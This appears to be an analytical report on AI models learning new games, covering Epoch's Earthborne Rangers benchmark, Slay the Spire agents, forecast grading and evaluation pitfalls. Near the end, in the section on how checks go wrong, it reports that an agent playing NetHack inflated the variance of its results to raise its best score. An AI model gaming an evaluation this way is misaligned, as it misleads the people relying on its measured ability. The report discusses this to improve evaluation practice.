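Epoch AI interpreted the results as evidence that AI systems remain "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material and tasks their developers trained them on. It thought focused training could plausibly raise scores on this and similar games, so the low scores probably meant that companies had not prioritized such games. Thirty plays with a clear score to aim for had not made up for the lack of training.

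Epoch did not train a model on the game, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It is also hard to refute, since if a later model does well, one can always suppose that its training covered more.

Epoch acknowledged that the harness was another possible explanation. It listed several things that might bring out better play, including code execution, web access, more elaborate harnesses, teams of agents, and records of expert games. Brief trials with code execution and two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, had not helped significantly.

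Scores also depended on when the harness compacted the context. In August, Epoch tested five models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and at around 90% of each model's context window. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. This setting could thus affect scores as much as the original strategy guide. It doesn't explain the flat scores in July, because the launch experiments had used the lower limit, at which both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher.

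### Fifteen people under similar conditions

From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI collected a human baseline to replace the single expert's recollection. It recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts, some of whom already knew the game. They played through a text interface on the same game engine as the models, with nearly the same information. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15. It labeled these levels "better than AI" and "expert performance", which suggests that models were reaching fewer than 10 objectives that summer.

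Each person had ten plays, and the score was the better of the last two. Anyone could stop early by announcing in advance that their next two plays would count. Two of the 15 dropped out and Epoch excluded them, leaving 13. The best score was a perfect 21.

Epoch had also switched to scoring the models on the better of their last two plays instead of an average. This raises scores for anyone whose results vary. A player who gets 6 or 10 objectives with equal probability averages 8, but the better of two such plays averages 9. People and models both gain from this, so the comparison remains fair as long as their results vary about equally.

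The baseline is among the more careful in this field, but it is small and does not represent ordinary players. Someone who completes ten plays has spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the game, and the two people who left might have scored lower than the rest.

### One card and a perfect score

GPT-6 Astra's results in September were far better than any earlier model's. Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, and Avery Yen published an update on 7 October. According to the summary on Ou's Epoch AI web page, Astra had got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card.

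The card lets a player avoid much of what makes the game hard, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had discovered how much it could do. On 22 September Epoch AI removed it from the game and all the reference material, because Epoch wanted to measure a broad ability to learn, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

Epoch banned the card after a model had done well on the test, which can look unfair. To check, it ran several other strong models without the card, and their scores did not change significantly. It replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from runs without the card. Astra's published score also comes from such a run, but older models keep their earlier scores.

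Epoch reports, in a 4 December copy of the benchmark page, that frontier models have averaged above the human median since Astra's release and have occasionally matched the best person. The comparison with the best person puts models under the ban at a disadvantage, because the human study ended before the ban and that player used the same card, which these models have to do without.

### Did Astra understand the game?

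Epoch accepts the exploit as legitimate play, and it does not seem to have depended on a programming error. To use it, Astra had to work out how the card's effect interacted with the rules for fatigue and travel, then plan its games around that interaction. Earlier models had the same card and the same text but did not find the exploit.

Strong play in an unfamiliar game often consists of finding a shortcut like this. In the 3-by-4 game, for example, O's half-turn strategy makes other tactics unnecessary, but using it doesn't suggest that a player has failed to understand the rules. The exploit is therefore good evidence that Astra understood the rules that mattered most for winning.

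It also exposed a gap in the test, because a player with this card could achieve all 21 objectives without demonstrating most of the skills Epoch intended them to require. A perfect score with the card is little evidence that the player could have managed fatigue or planned a route.

The results with the card are more relevant to forecasting whether an AI can play a new game well from its rulebook, since the card is part of the published game. The results under the ban are better for forecasting how well an AI picks up a complicated job with many parts. Neither score shows when Astra discovered the shortcut. Astra reasoned from the text if it found the shortcut before or during its first play, but learned from practice if it needed several plays.

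### Measuring improvement with the learning score

A high final score can come from learning or from starting well. To separate the two, Epoch AI introduced a learning score in late July. It has the model complete one run of ten plays and, separately, a run of only two plays in which the prompt tells it to score as high as possible at once. The learning score is

$$L = B_{10} - B_{2}$$

where $B_{10}$ is the better result from the last two plays of the long run, and $B_2$ is the better result from the short run. If a model gets 7 and 9 objectives at the end of a long run and 5 and 6 in a short one, its learning score is 9 − 6 = 3. Because both terms use the better of two plays, the advantage of counting only the better one roughly cancels out.

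In July the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained between two and three. Any real gain must come from the notes and summaries the models carried over. These gains are direct evidence against the claim in the July report's title, at least for the newest models.

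The smaller gains are less certain than the large one. Epoch now bases its main scores on five runs. If both averages in the formula come from five runs, and results typically vary by about three objectives from run to run, the 95% margin of error for the learning score would be about 3.7 objectives. A gain of five would exceed that margin, but a gain of two or three would not. But Epoch reports the gain of five for only one of its settings, and the best of several results tends to be partly luck.

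The learning score also penalizes a strong start. A model that achieves 19 objectives in the short run can gain at most two more, and one that finds the overpowered card immediately could gain almost nothing.

Epoch had to measure human learning differently, because people can't forget the game and start again. It took the better score from each person's last two plays and subtracted the better score from their first two. People knew that their first plays would not count, so they might have tried less hard early on, which would inflate the difference. Epoch reviewed the records and saw no sign that anyone had wasted early plays. Still, human and AI learning scores are only roughly comparable.

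### The audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version of EBR-bench. In a report dated 31 July, the auditors praised it as a game benchmark and identified one bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed in August. They were more critical of it as a measure of learning. According to Epoch, they thought it "may measure continual learning" but was weakened by poor elicitation. They had seen models leave contradictions in their notes and fill the notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

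| Suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Turn off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Impractical, because one play needs several compactions, but the comparison of ten plays with two serves a similar purpose |
| Make models reorganize their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more plays | Declined after trying 18, which cost much more and had little effect |
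| Warn models before compaction and schedule it between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, although Epoch found the idea compelling, because in practice people will use the developers' own methods |

Epoch says it wants to test models "out of the box", and its replies make sense for that purpose. They also limit what can be concluded from a low score, because some of the flat results in July may have come from bad note-taking by models that could have learned more if reminded to tidy their notes. Epoch acknowledges that the test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

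A more elaborate harness, added in September, lets a head agent delegate practice games to up to four other agents. This might help because models kept repeating the same strategies. The leaderboard still uses the single-agent version.

### Slay the Spire 2 and a library of advice

Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026, is another long game that shows its rules as text. The player fights through three acts of turn-based battles, adding cards to a deck along the way. One attempt, called a run, covers about 50 floors. The screen shows what each card does and what each enemy intends to do next, but not the order in which cards will be drawn. Difficulty rises from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10, where the player has to beat two final bosses in a row.

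In mid-2025, before the game was publicly available, Manifold's *Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0* gave a 25% chance that an AI would beat the lowest difficulty at release. The question's creator wanted a method feasible within a few days, which he thought would rule out the brute-force search some programs had used on the first game.

Early results were poor. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, cite a benchmark from May in which five configurations of frontier models won no games at all at Ascension 0. They built an agent that never sees a running record of its game. For each decision, the harness composes a new prompt from five kinds of text:

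1. fixed instructions
2. the format and legal actions for this kind of decision
3. the rules for the relevant cards, enemies and events
4. summaries of earlier runs
5. strategic advice that applies to the current situation

Gemini 3.1 Pro makes the important decisions, typically 67 per run. A faster model or ordinary software handles about 500 others. In the main experiment, the researchers played ten games under each of five conditions:

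| Condition | Wins in ten games |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3 |
| Full prompt, without advice or summaries | 4 |
| Full prompt with advice written by people | 6 |
| Full prompt with advice filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt with advice written by people and summaries of earlier runs | 6 |

The main result, a rise from 3 wins in ten games to 6 in ten, could easily be due to chance. Randomly dividing these 20 games, nine of them wins, into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a study would need about 42 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

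The comparison also mixes two changes, because the full prompt differs from the basic one in more than the advice. The fairer comparison for the skill library alone is 4 wins against 6 (p ≈ 0.66 on the same test). Cheng and colleagues are careful to call the result directional.

Even if the effect is real, much of it would come from the people who wrote the advice or the templates, so the experiment is more like Epoch's strategy guide than a test of whether a model can learn by itself. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost all five of their games with the stored material and all five without it.

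The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* concludes from this project that the problem lies less in the model than in the information it keeps from previous moves. Some of the evidence supports this. Two other agents that use Gemini 3.1 Pro and keep appending to one long record won none of their ten games, and in one of them the prompt grew to around 500,000 tokens. But those agents also differed in their tools, settings and instructions, and one often sent invalid actions. Cheng and colleagues leave a controlled comparison to later work.

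Their agent reached Ascension 6 to 8 when it could update its stored advice between runs. It moved up a level after each win and tried again after each loss, so reaching a level doesn't mean it could win reliably there. A player who wins one game in five would still advance after five attempts on average.

### SpireClimb: from struggling to 98%

In October, Epoch published results from a second game benchmark, SpireClimb, in which models play the original Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost no runs. Epoch estimates that the best human players win 85%.

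The first game is nearly ten years old, and its players have written a great deal about it. To see how much prior knowledge of the game helped, the researchers also tested models on its sequel, which was less familiar to them. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the first game did not come solely from prior knowledge.

That conclusion is reasonable, but Astra's higher score on the sequel doesn't show that familiarity made no difference, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Human win rates allow a rough correction. Top players win about 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times higher in the sequel. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its sequel runs instead of 35%. This small shortfall may not mean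 anything, because the human rates are estimates and top players have also practiced the sequel.

The sequel isn't entirely unfamiliar, either. Several of its characters and many of its ideas come from the first game, and by October people had been discussing the sequel online for seven months. A model could therefore have known a lot about how to play even if it hadn't seen a particular card. The result is stronger evidence that models can apply written rules than a win at Monopoly would be, but weaker evidence than a win at Earthborne Rangers would be.

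The contrast between Astra's 98% and its 17% again shows how small errors add up. If the danger in the sequel were spread evenly over 50 floors, a player who wins 35% of runs would die on about one floor in 48, and one who wins 95% on about one in 975. But many of the losses come late. In *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, an article on a Japanese game news site, Fujiwara (2026) reports a study in which the newest models struggled in the second half of runs at the first game's hardest difficulty because they played too safely. A choice that helps the player survive the next fight, such as adding another card, can leave the deck too weak for the final bosses.

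### A network trained on billions of decisions

A program can also become good at Slay the Spire 2 without reading any rules. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate neural network for each of six characters. At each decision, the game software lists the legal actions, and the network scores them and picks the highest. The network receives cards as numbers and categories rather than text, along with calculated results such as the damage a card will do.

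Training alternates between playing the game and updating the network. Hundreds of copies of the game run at once, and about half play full runs. The others practice single fights or the final pair of bosses, usually starting from positions the network reached in its own runs but with new random draws. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others, while limiting the size of each change. It evaluates a card choice by the fights that follow, because a card's value seldom shows immediately. The network usually receives a small reward for each floor, a larger one for each boss, and the largest for winning the run.

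The six networks made 14.2 billion decisions in training. The network for a character called the Defect made 6.7 billion of them. A run with that character takes about 800 decisions, so this is equivalent to over 8 million runs. At one hour per run, a person would need more than 900 years of nonstop play to complete that many.

This table compares win rates at the sequel's hardest difficulty:

| Player | Win rate |
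|---|---|
| Earlier trained networks | 2% to 16% |
| People of all levels who uploaded their runs | 11% to 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% |
| AlphaDefect | 62% to 77% |
| AlphaDefect with search in the hardest fights | 68% to 80% |
| Top human players (estimate) | about 95% |

The ranges cover different characters, and the players used different versions of the game. Astra also had to navigate the screen, while AlphaDefect received exact data. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of that data that identifies cards, relics and enemies, the network for one character won none of 1,000 runs, compared with 57.3% when it was included.

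The earlier networks, from *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), show that training on a game doesn't guarantee strong play. The best one won 39.3% of runs at Ascension 9 but only 15.6% at Ascension 10, where the second final boss appears. Chen and colleagues report that the networks did worse on average than Astra, which won 35% of its runs on the same version of the game.

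Human win rates also depend on who is playing. Cheng and colleagues cite the developer's figure of 16% for all players at the easiest difficulty, about the same as the rate for uploaded runs at the hardest difficulty. People who play at Ascension 10 and upload their results are presumably much more experienced than most. Astra's 35% at Ascension 10 is therefore well above a typical player's result and far below an expert's.

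Amber Eye, a hobbyist's program for Slay the Spire, needed even more practice. Its developer reports that it played about 460,000 games before it won one, according to Gigazine's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達*. After 13.8 million games, it was winning 90% of its games at the hardest difficulty.

Neither program could start playing another game from its rulebook, so their results are little help in forecasting when language models will be able to do so. They do help in interpreting the language models' scores. When choosing an action, AlphaDefect sees only what a human player can see, yet it wins about twice as often as Astra, so bad luck with the cards can't explain most of Astra's losses.

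The two approaches also need different amounts of training when a game changes. After the developers of Slay the Spire 2 added a sixth character, the Fool, Chen and colleagues trained a new network for it, which took three and a half days and 1.3 billion decisions. A language model can read the new character's cards and start playing immediately, although at Ascension 10 it would probably lose most of its runs.

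## December 2026: checking the forecasts against the results

By December 2026, frontier language models were, on average, outperforming the median person at the board game Earthborne Rangers. None of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 was about that exact result. Each had its own conditions, which have to be compared with the evidence before the forecast's probability can be graded.

### Grading a probability

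The grading itself is simple arithmetic. The *Brier score* of a forecast is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In April 2025, traders on Barnett's market gave a 39% chance that an AI would reach human level at a new type of video game by the end of the year. That forecast scores 0.39² ≈ 0.15 if no AI managed it and (0.39 − 1)² ≈ 0.37 if one did. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better to give no opinion.

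Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 39%. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $o$, answering 39% would have an expected penalty of 0.48 and answering 0% would have one of only 0.39, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.24 for 39% and 0.39 for 0%, so the forecaster does better by answering honestly.

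The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 39% forecast it is 0.94 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. It differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Someone who gave it exactly 0% gets an infinite penalty.

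### Why one question isn't enough

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. One event can't show this, since a 39% forecast allows for either outcome. Even with 20 independent events that each have a 40% chance, anywhere from 4 to 12 will happen in about 96% of cases. But 12 is also the expected number for a forecaster whose "40%" events happen 60% of the time. There are far fewer than 20 dated forecasts about unfamiliar games, and they aren't independent, because one very capable system could make several of them come true together.

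A short record can even favor the worse forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, somebody who says 0% every year will have a better score than somebody who correctly says 2%, until the catastrophe happens. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. Similarly, a forecaster who always expected language models to fail at unseen games would have had an excellent record until early 2026 and a bad one by September.

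The market on Carlini's board-game question also had only seven traders by October 2025. Even if its price of 51% for "by 2027" were the average of seven independent opinions that typically lay 25 points from the mean, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. But the traders could see the current price before they bet, and in such a small market one person can move the price with a small bet. The outcome won't be much of a test of their judgment either, because a forecast of 51% gets a Brier score of 0.24 if the event happens and 0.26 if it doesn't.

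### Carlini's conditions, one by one

Carlini's system has to handle any board game an ordinary shop might stock. The strongest result is for one game, Earthborne Rangers, which is longer and more complicated than most family games but has no rival players. Two studies that turned rulebooks into programs covered more games, ten in one and 360 in the other, but the researchers chose the games themselves. Nobody has picked family games at random and counted how many a system could play.

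The system also gets only the rules and no practice, while the casual player has already spent several hours on the game. Epoch's headline comparison gives models and people ten plays each. The newer models improved with practice, so they would look weaker on their first attempt. The comparison closest to Carlini's would be between a model's scores in a two-play run and people's scores in their first two plays. The code-writing system of Lehrach and colleagues doesn't meet the rules-only condition either, because it also received five recorded games.

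There is almost no evidence on video and audio. The models that played Slay the Spire worked from a screen, so they did have to find the cards and click on them. But a screen shows the whole game from a fixed position, and nobody blocks the view or offers a trade aloud. None of the tests by Epoch, ARC Prize or the university groups included a camera at a table or a conversation among players.

Obviously illegal moves disqualify the system. Programs written from rulebooks come closest to avoiding them, although they were unreliable at gin rummy. The gin rummy result is for an old model, and the newer tests provide little evidence about legality, because a computer game such as Slay the Spire doesn't let the player make an illegal move. The evidence lacks a count of illegal moves by a current model over complete games, without a list of legal moves to choose from.

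The last condition is that the model plays as well as a casual player. The best evidence is Epoch's small human baseline. Its players had more experience with the game than Carlini's casual player has, which makes the models' result more impressive. But the people and the models never played against each other, whereas in a family game they would.

If the first deadline is 1 January 2027, a judge who requires a demonstration would have to answer no. But Carlini asks whether a system *can* play, and a judge who doesn't require a demonstration would have to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

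Small changes in wording can make a question much easier to satisfy. One question in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, is in what year an AI will first beat a human at a board game that neither has played before. The list gives it one star out of three for importance. A single win is enough, so a program that picks random moves could satisfy it in a game with plenty of luck. The list also proposes something more useful, a "resolution council" that gives its best judgment where the written criteria don't settle the answer. Phrases like "obviously illegal" and "roughly as well" need such a council.

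### Random computer games

Alexander's question probably runs until the start of 2028, so it is too early to judge. The most favorable evidence so far is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, but those games change only when the player acts, unlike the shooters and flight simulators in his question. For those genres, the closest comparison between AI and human players is still AI GameStore, which has no published result for Astra.

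Alexander also requires the AI to improve at least a tenth as fast as an amateur. Epoch's learning scores measure something similar, but only for one board game. To answer his question properly, testers would need to choose computer games at random, record first attempts by both people and AI, and repeat the attempts to compare how quickly each improves.

### A test that could settle the board-game question

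The gaps in the evidence suggest what a decisive test would look like:

1. **Games.** List every family game published after the model's training ended, and commission a few more from designers who keep them secret. Draw 20 at random. Use other new games for setting up the system.
2. **System.** Before the draw, fix the model, harness, tools, spending limit and time per move. Do not give the system a list of legal moves.
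3. **People.** Recruit casual players who enjoy similar games, let them play each test game for about four hours, and ask them not to study strategy.
4. **Play.** Have the AI play each game ten times, and erase its notes after every play so that it gets no practice.
5. **Judging.** Count illegal moves by both the AI and the people. Ask a panel that doesn't know which is which to decide whether each one was obvious.

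The testers must also decide in advance what counts as success at one game. For a two-player game, they might require at least four wins in ten plays. An AI exactly as good as its opponents would pass this test about 83% of the time, and one that wins 30% of its plays would pass 35% of the time. With a single play, the figures would be 50% and 30%, which are much harder to tell apart. In a four-player game, an AI as good as its opponents would win a quarter of the time, so the standard has to be lower.

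It would also help to have a casual player take the AI's place in the same games. By the calculation above, a typical person would pass about 17 of 20 two-player games, and it would be unfair to expect more of the AI.

Such a test is affordable, at about $25,000 in wages, including the comparison with a person in the AI's seat. This assumes that each game takes an hour, that two opponents prepare for each one, and that wages are the $30 an hour that Epoch paid. The total is about a third more than Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost. Video and audio would add to the work, and testers could run a text version first to separate failures of play from failures of perception.

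### What 14 successes in 20 games would show

Suppose that the AI succeeds at 14 of the 20 games. The share of successes is $\hat p = 0.7$, and a standard 95% interval for the true share is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n = 20$ is the number of games and $z = 1.96$. This gives 48% to 85%. The AI might therefore be as good as a typical person, who passes 83%, or it might fail at more than half of all family games.

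| Successes | Games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 15 | 20 | 53% to 89% |
| 20 | 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 35 | 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 | 100 | 60% to 78% |

Even a perfect result in 20 games cannot show that the AI would succeed at 90% of family games. Replaying the same games makes the verdict on each one more reliable, but the testers need to try more different games to learn how the AI would do outside the sample.

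The rate of illegal moves is easier to estimate because each play contains many moves. If the AI makes 30 moves per play, the whole test includes 6,000. If none of them is illegal and errors are independent, the true rate is probably below one in 2,000. But errors from a misread rule aren't independent, so 6,000 moves in 20 games are weaker evidence than the same number spread across more games.

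### Forecasting from a trend

Without a decisive test, forecasters often extend past scores into the future. The simplest method is to draw a straight line through them, but a percentage can't rise forever. An S-shaped curve starts slowly, climbs fastest in the middle and levels off near a ceiling. One common version is

$$S(t) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the score reaches 50% and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

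The choice of curve can affect a forecast more than the data does. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to about 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. A straight line through the March and July scores reaches 62.7% more than four months after July, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches it in about five weeks. The S-shaped curve's forecast was closer to the actual date.

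That success proves little, since a curve can always be chosen to fit two points exactly and the example was picked after the result was known. The curve would also have predicted a score of 99.9% in about February 2027, but Astra reached that score in September with a different harness that preserved its reasoning.

After a model reaches 99.9%, the test can no longer measure further progress. Scores also become hard to compare when a test changes. Epoch banned one card in Earthborne Rangers, so Astra's scores from before and after the ban shouldn't be plotted as one trend. A forecaster who ignored the ban could mistake a lower score for a loss of ability when the model had only lost a shortcut.

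### A doubling every three months?

The boldest trend claim about learning comes from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company that owns TikTok. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The agents could try things out, submit their work for scoring, and use the feedback to improve it. The average score over time closely followed the curve

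$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets the steepness.

GPT-5.5's average scores show how useful such a curve is. It scored 36.8 points after two hours, 42.1 after four and 46.3 after eight. A curve through these three values predicts 48.2 after twelve hours, and the actual score was 48.4. A straight line through the last two values, plotted against the logarithm of time, is nearly as accurate, predicting 48.8. The two predictions for 72 hours differ by about six points. Longer runs on some of the tasks support a curve that levels off, though several S-shaped curves fit about equally well, with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points.

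The claim about doubling compares older and newer models over the same length of time. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100. They defined learning speed as the points a model gained in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A line through the two best models at each release date gives a doubling roughly every three months. ByteDance Seed's own summary, *EdgeBench* (2026), gives the release dates of the compared models as September 2025 to May 2026.

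There is good evidence that the agents learned from feedback. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points when it worked continuously for 12 hours, but 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. Luck over many attempts therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Newer models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so their gains did not come simply from submitting more often.

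The rate of doubling is less certain. It is based on less than a year of results, and the first gain was small, so a small error in measuring it would change the rate a lot. If the first model gained 3 points and the last gained 24, the gain grew by a factor of 8, but a one-point error in the first gain would make that factor 6 or 12. The trend also can't continue for long on this scale. From a starting score of 7, no model can gain more than 93 points, so a gain of 25 points could double only once.

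Games make up 8 of the 134 tasks (6%), and a set of 18 tasks with the same proportions would include only one. All eight are existing titles, such as NetHack and the text adventure Trinity. In five of them, the agent writes a program that plays the game instead of choosing the moves itself. The doubling claim is therefore weak evidence about how soon a model will be able to play a new board game from its rulebook, especially since Carlini's question allows no practice.

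### Does a doubling of ability mean anything?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues for a more basic objection that applies to all such trends, which is that nobody has a sound unit for measuring what AI can do. An extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on a test may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one, depending on which questions the model already answers correctly. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

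Lewis gives an example from METR, a research organization that estimates the length of task a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady improvement in a model looks explosive when measured in minutes.

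He also suspects that changes in the tests explain part of an apparent acceleration in 2024. Newer tests may separate models of similar ability more sharply, which would make the same improvement look larger. He says his evidence for this is far from conclusive.

Many forecasts don't need a unit of measurement, which partly answers Lewis. Carlini asks whether a system plays about as well as a casual player, which only requires ranking one against the other. Lewis accepts that higher scores usually indicate a better model, even if they can't show how much better.

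Games also provide a better scale than most tests do. Let each player have a strength $s$ such that the odds of player A beating player B are $s_A/s_B$. If an AI's win rate against casual players rises from 20% to 33% and then to 50%, its odds go from 1:4 to 1:2 to 1:1. Its strength doubles each time, which doubles its odds against any opponent. Lewis himself describes this method and agrees that winning odds are close to what people mean by being good at a game.

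He also lists its limits. Luck makes strong players look closer to weak ones, and perfect play sets a ceiling. In the 3-by-4 game, for example, anyone who knows the half-turn strategy never loses as O, so further skill can't reduce their losses. The scale also applies to only one game at a time, which is a more serious limit for this subject. The ability to learn new games would have to be measured across many games, perhaps as the share of them at which an AI succeeds, and that brings back the problem of the missing unit.

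The choice between extrapolating a success rate and extrapolating its log-odds matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Suppose that an AI's success rate on new games rises from 20% to 35% in six months. If the percentage keeps rising at the same pace, it will reach 50% after another 6 months and 99% after 26. If the log-odds rise steadily instead, the success rate will reach 50% after about 5 months and 99% after about 41.

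### How checks go wrong

The most obvious way to spoil a check is to change the criteria after seeing the result. Judges often have an honest reason to do this, as with Epoch's card ban, and when the terms are vague they can easily do it without noticing. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use. A forecaster who can choose among them afterwards will seldom have to admit a mistake. Judges can limit the damage by publishing the verdicts under both the original and the revised criteria.

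Choosing the best harness after seeing the results is harder to detect. Suppose an AI has a true success rate of 60% on new games, and testers try it with five equally good harnesses on 20 games each. The best of the five results will average between 14 and 15 successes, although the AI's expected score is 12. Reporting the best of many attempts inflates results in the same way. While developing EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent playing NetHack had made its results more variable to increase its chance of a high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

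A harness can also favor one model over another. In the transport game OpenTTD, GPT-5.5 scored 28.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 11.9 with the standard EdgeBench harness. With a setting that made the agent write down a goal and keep working toward it, GPT-5.5 rose to 39.8 and GPT-5.4 fell to 1.2. An evaluator who chose that setting because it suited GPT-5.5 would report a gap of 38.6 points instead of 16.2.

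Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, in which testers conclude that a model can't do something when their set-up prevented it. Astra's lower score with the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness is the clearest example. In a smaller example from EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window five times as large. A failure is therefore informative only if the testers seriously tried to get the model's best performance. They can catch some problems by first using the same set-up on a game that the model has already played well. If the model fails there, the set-up is probably at fault.
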